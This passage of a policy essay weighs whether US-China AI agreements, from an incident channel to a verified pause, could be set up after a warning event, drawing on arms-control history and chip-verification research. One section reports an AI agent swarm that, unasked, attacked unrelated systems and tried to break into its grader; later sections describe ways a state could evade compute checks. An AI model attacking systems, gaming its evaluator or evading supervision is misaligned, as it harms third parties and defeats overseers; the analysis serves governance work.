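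The Montreal Protocol took longer, and it is harder to say which date to count from. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, as two chemists warned in 1974. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the United Nations Environment Programme adopted a research plan in 1977, and governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention. They completed it in Vienna in March 1985. It committed them mainly to research and monitoring, but EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains that it also allowed talks to begin on a protocol with real restrictions.

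Two months later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Both publications credit this discovery with spurring governments on. The National Security Archive (2024), which publishes declassified American documents, dates the start of formal negotiations to December 1986. The negotiations took nine months.

But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005) that most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. He considered the treaty a preventive measure against an unproven danger. Firm evidence that CFCs were to blame came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Benedick took part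 in the talks, so his account of what the negotiators believed deserves a lot of weight, although a frightening discovery can move politicians even while scientists are still arguing about its cause. If he is right, the 28 months in the table do not measure a reaction to a crisis, and the 13 years from the first scientific warning to the signing would be the more relevant interval.

The negotiations also nearly collapsed in Washington. In early 1987 officials from several departments began to question the science again and opposed the deeper cuts that American diplomats were seeking. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that their doubts could "reopen the entire international negotiation". In May the president's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut were about 100 times the costs. Reagan sided with Shultz in June, less than three months before the signing.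 Leicht expects this kind of change of mind to restart AI negotiations repeatedly, but in this case the president stopped it.

Each of the four agreements dealt with one narrow subject, and none involved sending inspectors to search for violations on another country's territory. In each case, people had done substantial work before the shock date in the table. Having few parties helped speed up the hotline and the test ban, which needed only two and three governments to agree, but it cannot explain how quickly states agreed after Chernobyl.

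### Plans that took decades or failed

The United States proposed the Baruch Plan within a year of Hiroshima, but moving quickly did not secure an agreement. The plan called for international control of atomic energy, with inspection of nuclear facilities. It won a vote at the United Nations in December 1946, but the Soviet Union refused to accept it, according to TIME's chronology of the test ban talks. The plan was broad, relied on intrusive inspection, and asked a country without atomic weapons to trust a process designed by the only country that had them.

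The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, was signed 23 years after Hiroshima, but the diplomacy took much less time. The Office of the Historian traces the treaty to an approach that Secretary of State Dean Rusk made to America's allies in December 1962, five and a half years before the signing and more than seven years before the treaty entered into force. West Germany and France had reservations, and the Soviet Union was unenthusiastic. Work on non-proliferation continued only sporadically in 1963 because the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to the test ban.

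Agreement on chemical weapons took longest. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, counts from the first large-scale use of gas in 1915. The Geneva Protocol banned its use in war ten years later, but states did not agree on a comprehensive ban, with inspections of declared facilities, until 1993. The gap is partly due to a world war and the Cold War, so it is weak evidence of how long it takes to draft an inspection regime. Still, states found it much easier to promise not to use a weapon than to give it up and let others check that they had.

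Test ban diplomacy had a similar history. A treaty banning all nuclear tests, including underground ones, opened for signature only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the most recent attempt to respond to a global disaster. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a binding agreement in 2021 and, according to WHO, adopted it on 20 May 2025. They left the hardest issue to an annex, under which countries would share samples and data on dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines and treatments that others made from them. The Star's *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) reported that the agreement cannot take effect without the annex. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly extended the talks. By November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement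 PABS Annex* (2026), member states aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 pandemic began. States would then still have to ratify the agreement.

Covid killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so the delay cannot be because the crisis was too small. The agreement covers many subjects, and the unresolved one divides countries that expect to supply pathogens from those that expect to make the medicines.

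No comparable disaster has driven the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If the experts finish on time, the draft will come 15 years after discussions began.

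Military technology changed a great deal during those years. Dasdan cites estimates that Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025. People still steer most of them, but by late 2025 some could pursue and strike a target on their own once an operator had locked them on to it. Radio jamming gave both Russia and Ukraine a strong reason to develop more autonomous drones, regardless of the talks in Geneva.

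### Do states need a shared goal or a ready text?

The researcher David Manheim uses some of these cases to answer the common objection that nobody yet knows what an AI treaty's technical rules should be. He argues that negotiators can work out the rules if their governments want largely the same thing. The important questions at the start are whether experts agree that all countries face a serious common risk and whether states could verify and enforce an agreement.

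He cites the Pandemic Agreement as an example of talks without a shared goal. Some governments wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger health systems, better supply chains or more attention to animal disease. He thinks the result mixed everyone's proposals and contained hardly any real commitments. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where governments broadly agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and pursued that goal over several decades through a series of treaties on different parts of the problem. For AI, he suggests the equivalent goal that nobody builds superintelligence until people are sure it is safe. He thinks talks should begin now because coordination between countries is slow, and he sees no need to settle every threshold first because many treaties include procedures for updating their rules.

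The pandemic case supports Manheim fairly well, but the nuclear cases support him less. He notes that the Soviet answer to the Baruch Plan shared its goal of preventing the production and use of atomic weapons. The two governments disagreed about how to reach that goal, which blocked any treaty against proliferation for two decades. The test ban negotiators also shared an aim for years but could not agree on how many inspectors to admit. Manheim's second condition, that states can verify an agreement, covers this problem. But it means that at least one technical question has to be answered before a strong treaty is possible. In 1963 the superpowers avoided that question by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

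Preparation also mattered more in the quick cases than Manheim's argument suggests. A ready draft let the Moscow negotiators finish in ten days, and the Vienna experts built on existing guidelines. This supports Leicht's advice to write short, narrow proposals before a crisis. A ready text probably saves months once governments want an agreement, but the Baruch Plan shows that it cannot make unwilling governments agree.

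### How well does the record fit AI?

The nine cases are a poor sample of crises because the list includes only those followed by an agreement or an attempt to get one. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to no treaty on reporting accidents. The fallout from Bikini led to no test ban for nine years. A crisis can even set talks back. In May 1960, when the nuclear powers seemed close to a test ban, the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and the opportunity was lost.

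Three of the nine cases led to an agreement within a year, a rate of one in three. If the list omits just twenty other crises after which governments agreed on nothing, the rate falls to about one in ten. Nobody knows how many such crises are missing, so the table shows that states can act within months but can't be used to estimate how often they do. But the slow cases overstate how long negotiation takes, because counting from Hiroshima or the gas attacks of 1915 includes long periods when hardly anyone was negotiating.

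The quick agreements also required governments to give up little they valued. The test ban let both superpowers keep improving their weapons through underground tests, and in August 1963, the month it was signed, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing higher-yield tests. The hotline and the notification convention limited only what governments could keep secret. An agreement to halt or slow AI would have to restrict work that companies and armies are eager to continue.

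CFCs are a partial counterexample. Thousands of products contained them, and Benedick told the Senate that billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on them. European governments defended their chemical companies, and American negotiators once found an official European instruction drafted on a company's letterhead. Governments limited CFCs anyway, before anyone had proved the harm. They first planned to cut them by about half, then tightened the limits as the evidence improved and expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

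But CFCs had been on the market since the 1930s, and manufacturers could develop and sell substitutes. If the talks had failed, the courts would probably have forced the US government to impose cuts on American companies alone, so those companies also had a reason to accept a treaty. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that states can phase out a profitable product, but weaker evidence that they can stop a technology while it is still improving quickly and every major power hopes to lead in it.

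Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and judges that AI is harder to control on most of them. The point he weights most is that the same AI has both military and commercial uses, so limiting one would also restrict the other. He also thinks that AI has no close substitutes, whereas armies could replace gas with conventional weapons, and that leading in AI brings a country prestige, while using gas would disgrace it. AI training is harder to observe than nuclear material, though large data centres are partly visible. Dasdan says these are his own judgements, not measurements.

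Dasdan also notes that decades passed between the first use of chemical and nuclear weapons and a comprehensive treaty, and that governments learned from that use. For AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, he argues, the rules would have to be in place before anyone deployed it. Governments would have from the first credible evidence of a dangerous ability until the deployment of AI that has it. Dasdan conjectures that this period will be shorter than the historical intervals, but he warns that the comparison is uneven because those intervals can be measured and the one for AI can't be yet. His comparison also leaves out the quick, narrow agreements. A year would be enough time to agree on another hotline, though far too little for a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

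## Would AI progress leave time to agree after a warning?

Many governments will probably accept burdensome limits on AI only after a warning event, meaning an incident or result that persuades them of the danger before the worst harm is done. An agreement prompted by a warning can work only if its setup time is shorter than the time between the warning and the point of no return. That point comes when an agreement can no longer prevent the harm, perhaps because people have lost control of an AI system or because one country has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

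Any hesitation before the talks begin also uses up part of the interval. If governments take six months to decide that they want limits and three years to put the limits and checks into effect, the warning has to come at least three and a half years before the point of no return. With the same six months of hesitation, an AI incident channel set up as quickly as the 1963 hotline, in about five months, would need about eleven months' warning.

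### Why a slow takeoff helps twice

A warning event requires AI that can do something alarming but not yet anything irreversible. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks, so they could hardly have caused a convincing warning event. A slow takeoff lengthens the period between harmless AI and unstoppable AI, which gives more chances for a warning and more time to act after one.

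A simple model shows both effects. Suppose this period lasts W years, serious incidents happen at random, on average once every two years, and any incident persuades governments immediately. The chance of at least one warning is 1 − exp(−W/2). If an agreement takes L years to set up, the chance of a warning early enough to complete one is 1 − exp(−(W − L)/2) when W is greater than L, and zero otherwise.

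| Length of the period | Chance of any warning | Chance of a warning in time for a five-month channel | Chance of a warning in time for a three-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 years | 63% | 55% | 0% |
| 4 years | 86% | 83% | 39% |
| 6 years | 95% | 94% | 78% |
| 10 years | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The main question for the channel is whether a warning comes at all, but the time left afterwards matters much more for the limit, which takes three years of work. If the period lasts six years instead of two, the chance of any warning rises from 63% to 95%, while the chance of a warning early enough to complete the limit rises from zero to 78%. A fast takeoff might bring more incidents per month, since AI would gain dangerous abilities more quickly, but a two-year period would still be too short to complete the limit, however many incidents occurred.

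Davidson gives even odds that takeoff will last less than three years, which roughly indicates how likely the upper rows are. In a takeoff that short, an agreement that took three years to reach would come after the takeoff had ended, even if the warning came on the first day. To agree in time, governments would have to act on an earlier event, from when AI was still well below human level at research.

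However, early incidents tend to be less convincing, because sceptics can reasonably dismiss AI that can do only minor damage. By the time AI can do enough damage to convince them, it is closer to the point of no return. The problem is worse if progress accelerates. In one model of an 18-month takeoff, half of the gain in capability comes in the last three months, so a warning that came after the first half of that gain would leave only three months to respond.

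### Warnings that outsiders miss or misread

In a fast takeoff, the most alarming evidence might never become known outside the AI companies, because they can use their best models for research long before they sell them. The warning might be a test in which a model evades its supervisors, or a sudden rise in the speed of research, and governments would learn of it only if someone inside the company told them.

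The London foreign-policy institute Chatham House points out that developers have strong commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do. Apart from a few government AI security institutes, hardly anyone outside the companies can check their claims. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in every leading company to report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. This would help, but a secret project could refuse to admit them.

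Governments can also recognize a warning and respond by speeding up. An incident in which AI agents break into computers shows that such agents are both dangerous and powerful. One government may conclude that nobody should build them, while another may conclude that it can't let a rival have better ones. For example, Kennedy responded to the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 with new American tests.

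In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly treated evidence of harm as a reason to stay ahead. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead. He called this the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, PBS News had also written, in the headline of *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), that each country saw the other as the problem.

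The table above leaves out this possibility. If a warning in time is 78% likely but governments are as likely to race as to negotiate after it, the chance of a timely agreement falls to 39%, and it is lower still if talks might fail.

### Must governments wait for a crisis?

Chatham House argues that a substantive and durable system of AI governance may emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse politically than coordinating. It considers cooperation before then nearly impossible. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to bind them through a treaty. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to its training processes or to confidential model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up a model). International institutions have little enforcement power, and governments disagree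 even about basic facts.

Governments' limited money and expertise are a further obstacle. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023 and since renamed. Even a government that wanted to impose limits might lack the staff and computers to judge whether a company was complying.

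A crisis would remove some of these obstacles much faster than others. American politicians could change their minds within days, and money could follow within weeks. Training inspectors would take longer, and a frightened Chinese government might be no more willing than before to show foreigners its models. An AI crisis might therefore lead first to an agreement without intrusive checks, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

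If Chatham House is right about politics and takeoff is fast, durable governance would arrive too late. Its argument therefore supports preparing for a crisis, as Leicht recommends, but does little to justify waiting for one.

In 2023, researchers working on international limits on AI training tried to estimate how long a response would take. They used the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible, though not inevitable. An accident could bring about such a moment, but so could a speech by an influential person. Different groups can also reach it at different times, and policymakers might do so before the public.

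Their agreement would have regulated risky training runs in the United States and China, with inspections. They thought it about 90% likely that this would first require a risk awareness moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries. They estimated about a 40% chance of serious negotiations if policymakers and the public in both countries had reached that point and campaigners pushed hard. This figure combines a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would first agree informally on what they wanted with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. They estimated that it would take about four years to get from the risk awareness moment to a signed agreement, with a 90% range of two to eight years.

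A second forecast, also from 2023, gave a 60% chance that policymakers would have such a moment by 2026 if they had not already had one. It put an agreement's entry into force at about six months after signature, and the first inspections about six months after that. Overall, it gave at least a 40% chance that the agreement would be working in time to be useful.

By late 2026 the first part of this forecast looked half right. Some world leaders called for a slowdown at the United Nations in September, which few would have done in 2023, and the forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that costly measures were politically possible in Washington. But Trump still opposed international limits. This fits Chatham House's observation that the United States can restrain its own companies without a treaty. The mixed result also exposes a weakness of the concept, which has no clear test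 for whether extreme measures have become possible.

If September 2026 does count as the moment, four years of negotiation would lead to a signature in September 2030, and the first inspections would follow in autumn 2031. That five-year delay would be disastrous if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but would do no harm if the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is right about 2050. In the exponential model used earlier, a five-year setup has a 40% chance of being finished in time if the average wait for dangerous AI is about five and a half years, and a 19% chance if the average wait is three years.

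### From a swarm of agents to a summit

The best recent test of how governments respond to a warning began with an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents that, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He says some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and he compares the swarm to a fanatically devoted collective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation dated 26 August 2026.

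The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, which Amodei admits makes it easy to dismiss. He replies that a swarm with the same aims but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that other companies, including his own, have had similar though less severe incidents. This is a reasonable argument from a near miss, but it can only persuade governments that accept a prediction about future models. Politicians who judge the incident only by its damage will see little reason to act.

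Amodei's September essay, which makes this argument, gives a second reason for alarm. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says this recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. He is well placed to know what is happening at Anthropic, but he gives no measurement of the acceleration. The outside estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to move their dates forward in November somewhat supports his claim. Neither his account nor that estimate shows how long the acceleration will last.

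If Amodei is right, there is less time to agree after a warning than past progress suggests. Diplomats might estimate in August that they have three years to reach an agreement, then find in December that they have only two.

The two governments most able to respond were already due to meet. The table shows what happened, with time measured from METR's report because that report gave the public an outside account of the incident.

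| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation | 0 |
| 19–20 September | Bessent discusses an incident channel with Chinese officials | 24–25 |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi meet at the White House | 29 |
| 25 September | The White House announces a dialogue and a channel | 30 |
| 16 November | The United States tightens restrictions on AI chips for China | 82 |
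| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | 85 |

Thirty days is much shorter than the nearly eight months between the Cuban missile crisis and the hotline agreement, but the incident may explain little of that speed. China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials who already met about tariffs could add AI to the agenda without creating a new forum, and Xi's visit gave them a deadline. Without the trade talks, the response would probably have taken longer.

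On the morning of Trump's summit with Xi, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position. Yet at the summit, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's words committed China to nothing specific, so they don't show that he would have accepted a binding limit if Trump had offered one.

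Trump and Xi agreed to set up a forum and a communication channel on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes the forum as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it. *Urgent* (2026), from China's official news agency Xinhua, confirms the dialogue and the channel but still calls the technology artificial intelligence. Both governments said the next round would take place in November.

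Neither government agreed to train smaller models, slow its companies or admit inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chernobyl convention, by contrast, had specified what governments must report.

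### What came of the November talks

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to keep competing but to use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models and to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would have gone further than a hotline, because it could help the two governments agree on which abilities are dangerous.

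The published results were narrower. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement is a useful limit on military uses of AI if armies observe it, but it does not limit the development of more capable models. Bessent did not describe any way for either country to check the other's compliance.

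The Chinese account does not mention the military commitment. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither this account nor the Reuters report on Bessent's remarks describes an exchange of testing methods or mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held the November round as planned.

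Trump's position may have shifted a little. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC he and Xi both saw value in some minimum safeguards, though they had not discussed what the minimum would be. In September he had expected no safeguards. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he also said he would not allow strong regulation to hold the technology back, so his change of tone is weak evidence that limits are coming.

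Meanwhile, competition intensified. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved despite the leaders' warmth. Chip restrictions might slow Chinese AI, but they also give Beijing a reason to distrust American talk of safety, just as Goldstein distrusts China's.

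### A quick response with little in it

Those who expected little from the summits were right. Eighty-five days after METR's report, the two governments had a dialogue with no published results, a channel with no published rules and a promise about military decisions that only one of them had described in public. None of these measures would stop a company in either country from training a more dangerous model.

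CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September meeting had produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts considered it important because the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments had also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. In October, experts at the Brookings Institution discussed practical ways to conduct the AI talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

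The test ban talks give the optimists some support, since they were hardly serious at first but led to the draft that negotiators took up in 1963. Regular meetings between American and Chinese officials could likewise produce a definition of a serious incident, or a common set of tests, that their leaders could adopt quickly after a worse scare. This would shorten the setup time, the part of the condition that diplomats can most easily change. But these meetings may have less time than the test ban talks, which had eight years to become serious.

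Amodei's warning leaves much less time. Counted from September 2026, his 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027. If the channel between the US and China were set up as quickly as the 1963 hotline, it would be working in late February 2027, just before the earliest of those dates. A limit on AI development that took three years from the September summit to come into effect would start in September 2029.

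If a swarm did escape, a quick message through the channel might still help both countries contain it, or persuade one that the other had not launched an attack. That depends on decisions the governments had not announced by mid-November, including who answers an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

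## How long would a verified pause take to set up, and how long could it hold?

A pause in AI development would probably need inspectors, so how long it takes to set up depends partly on how the two sides check on each other. Governments could start counting chips within months, but checks that reveal less about a country's AI would take years to develop.

A pause may also become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. If factories keep making chips, a country that cheats in the second year can advance faster than one that cheats in the first.

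### Which checks could start at once?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: finding existing AI chips, following new ones from the factory to a monitored data centre, and making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work. New chips are the easiest to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

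*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long governments would need to prepare each verification method. It assumes strong political support for an agreement and a potential violator with the skills and budget of a major state.

| Check | Time to prepare |
|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Under 1 year |
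| Inspectors who count the chips in declared data centres | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images of large data centres | Under 1 year |
| Cutting the power to a data centre | Under 1 year |
| Joint control of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | Under 2 years |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case, added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
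| Re-running samples of declared work in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years |
| Timed signals that show roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
| New chips with checks built in | 2–5 years |

All the quick checks except satellite images require a country to let foreigners into its data centres or tell them what it owns. Inspectors could go further and read the code running on the chips. That would need no new technology, but it might expose some of a government's most closely guarded secrets. Fear of spying also held up the test ban talks.

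Most of the slower checks are meant to establish the same things while revealing less. For example, a data centre's operator could keep a detailed record of what its chips had done. A second data centre, trusted by both sides, would repeat small samples of the work and report only whether the results matched. Both governments would first have to be confident that nobody had built a secret flaw into the second data centre's chips, which might take years of joint work.

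Slowing the data links between chips is a cheaper compromise. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions in text send out very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow links between groups. In one of Scher and Thiergart's worked examples, training across such links ran about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of its Llama model, even after a generous allowance for data compression. They warn that the method would work less well if developers came to use most of their computing power to generate training data, since each group could do that separately.

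A much faster schedule is possible if governments accept intrusive inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give countries 120 days after its draft treaty enters into force to find their AI chips, list them and move them into declared data centres. The rule covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then have continuous access, and operators would have to switch off any chips if inspectors couldn't tell what they were doing.

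Switching chips off is reliable but expensive, because the same chips run AI services that the treaty would permit. Better technology would make a pause cheaper and less intrusive, but governments could start one without it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-trained team. The other three rely on features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

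### How far away are the better checks?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least developed. It estimates that a meter inside each chip to count its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had one. The total, five and a half to eight years, is much longer than Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to five.

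The difference is mainly about how quickly new chips replace old ones. If the world's computing power doubles every six months, chips made in the past year supply three-quarters of it, so a new design could spread quickly. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and old chips without meters would still be usable even as their share shrank. So they also want to retrofit existing chips, which they think might take one or two years if governments were already tracking them.

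Research on verification is still at an early stage. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator was cooperating. Nobody had systematically tested it on operators who disguised their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) begins to fill that gap by measuring the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip, including when training was hidden within work declared as ordinary service to users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that both sides could check it later. The device is still a schematic design, so engineers have yet to show that it would withstand an attack by a state.

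These delays matter a lot if timelines are short. In the exponential model used earlier, with an average wait of three years for dangerous AI, checks that take 120 days to put in place have a 90% chance of being ready in time. The chance falls to 51% for checks that take two years and 7% for those that take eight. These figures leave out the time spent negotiating, but engineers can develop the checks while diplomats negotiate. If an agreement takes four years to negotiate, a check that takes four years to develop need not delay it if both start together.

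### Why does the chip threshold keep falling?

Waiting for better checks can make a pause harder to verify, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The smallest group of chips that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. If 1,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model today, 333 will be enough in a year, 111 in two years and 37 in three.

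Small groups of chips are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues also think data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

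The 2023 forecasts described earlier implied that about five years would pass between governments recognising the danger and the first inspections. If a group of chips must number at least 10,000 to be dangerous at the start of that period, about 41 will be enough by the end. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary buildings, whereas satellites could have helped them find the larger group.

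The draft treaty's limit shows the same effect. The treaty would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to do that many. After two years of typical progress in algorithms, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A fast takeoff could make the threshold fall much faster, because AI would be doing the research on algorithms. If three years of progress happened in one, the threshold would fall from 1,000 chips to 37 in that year.

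Cheaters could also spread a training run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They think a state might well accept the extra cost, even if it were 30%.

Some chips are already hard to locate. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It used public sources to find the buildings that housed 15% of them. It could link 15.7 million to an owner, but hundreds of thousands or even millions had no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies with legal powers to demand sales records could do much better.

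Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of the three tasks to become impractical as the threshold falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones remain feasible, although both cost more when there are more places to monitor. If governments can track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden ones once, at the start. Those hidden chips would gradually wear out, but the ones still working would become more useful as algorithms improved.

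To stop the threshold from falling, the draft treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think compliance can be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are.

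The falling threshold is a serious problem for an agreement that must prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability. It matters less if the aim is only to stop one country from pulling far ahead, because developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms and would usually stay ahead. Governments with that aim could concentrate on the largest data centres.

### How quickly could a cheat catch up?

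Once a pause begins, its survival depends on whether each country could respond in time if the other cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one country secretly resumes development while the other stays paused. The response window is the time the other country has to detect and respond to the breakout before the cheater's gain becomes decisive.

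Suppose that the follower cheats. Each month it gains a fixed amount of capability, *a*, from its own research. It also learns from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fraction *d* of the remaining gap each month. A gap of size *G* therefore shrinks at a monthly rate of

a + dG.

Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time, in months:

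T = ln(1 + u)/d, where u = dG₀/a.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *G₀* is the gap when the leader stopped, and *u* is the ratio of the follower's initial gain from diffusion to its gain from its own research. If *u* is 3.9 and *d* is 0.133, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows and ends up relying on its own slower research.

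Gan's main results use a fuller version in which the follower's research also speeds up as it gets more chips and better AI. Computing power doubles every six months, but doubling the pace of research takes four times the computing power, so research capacity doubles once a year. A follower that starts cheating later begins with the same AI but more chips, so it catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later. Outside observers would see no change in the gap between the two countries' models during that time.

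### When is cheating worth it?

Gan then asks whether both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. In the model, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country develops more capable AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

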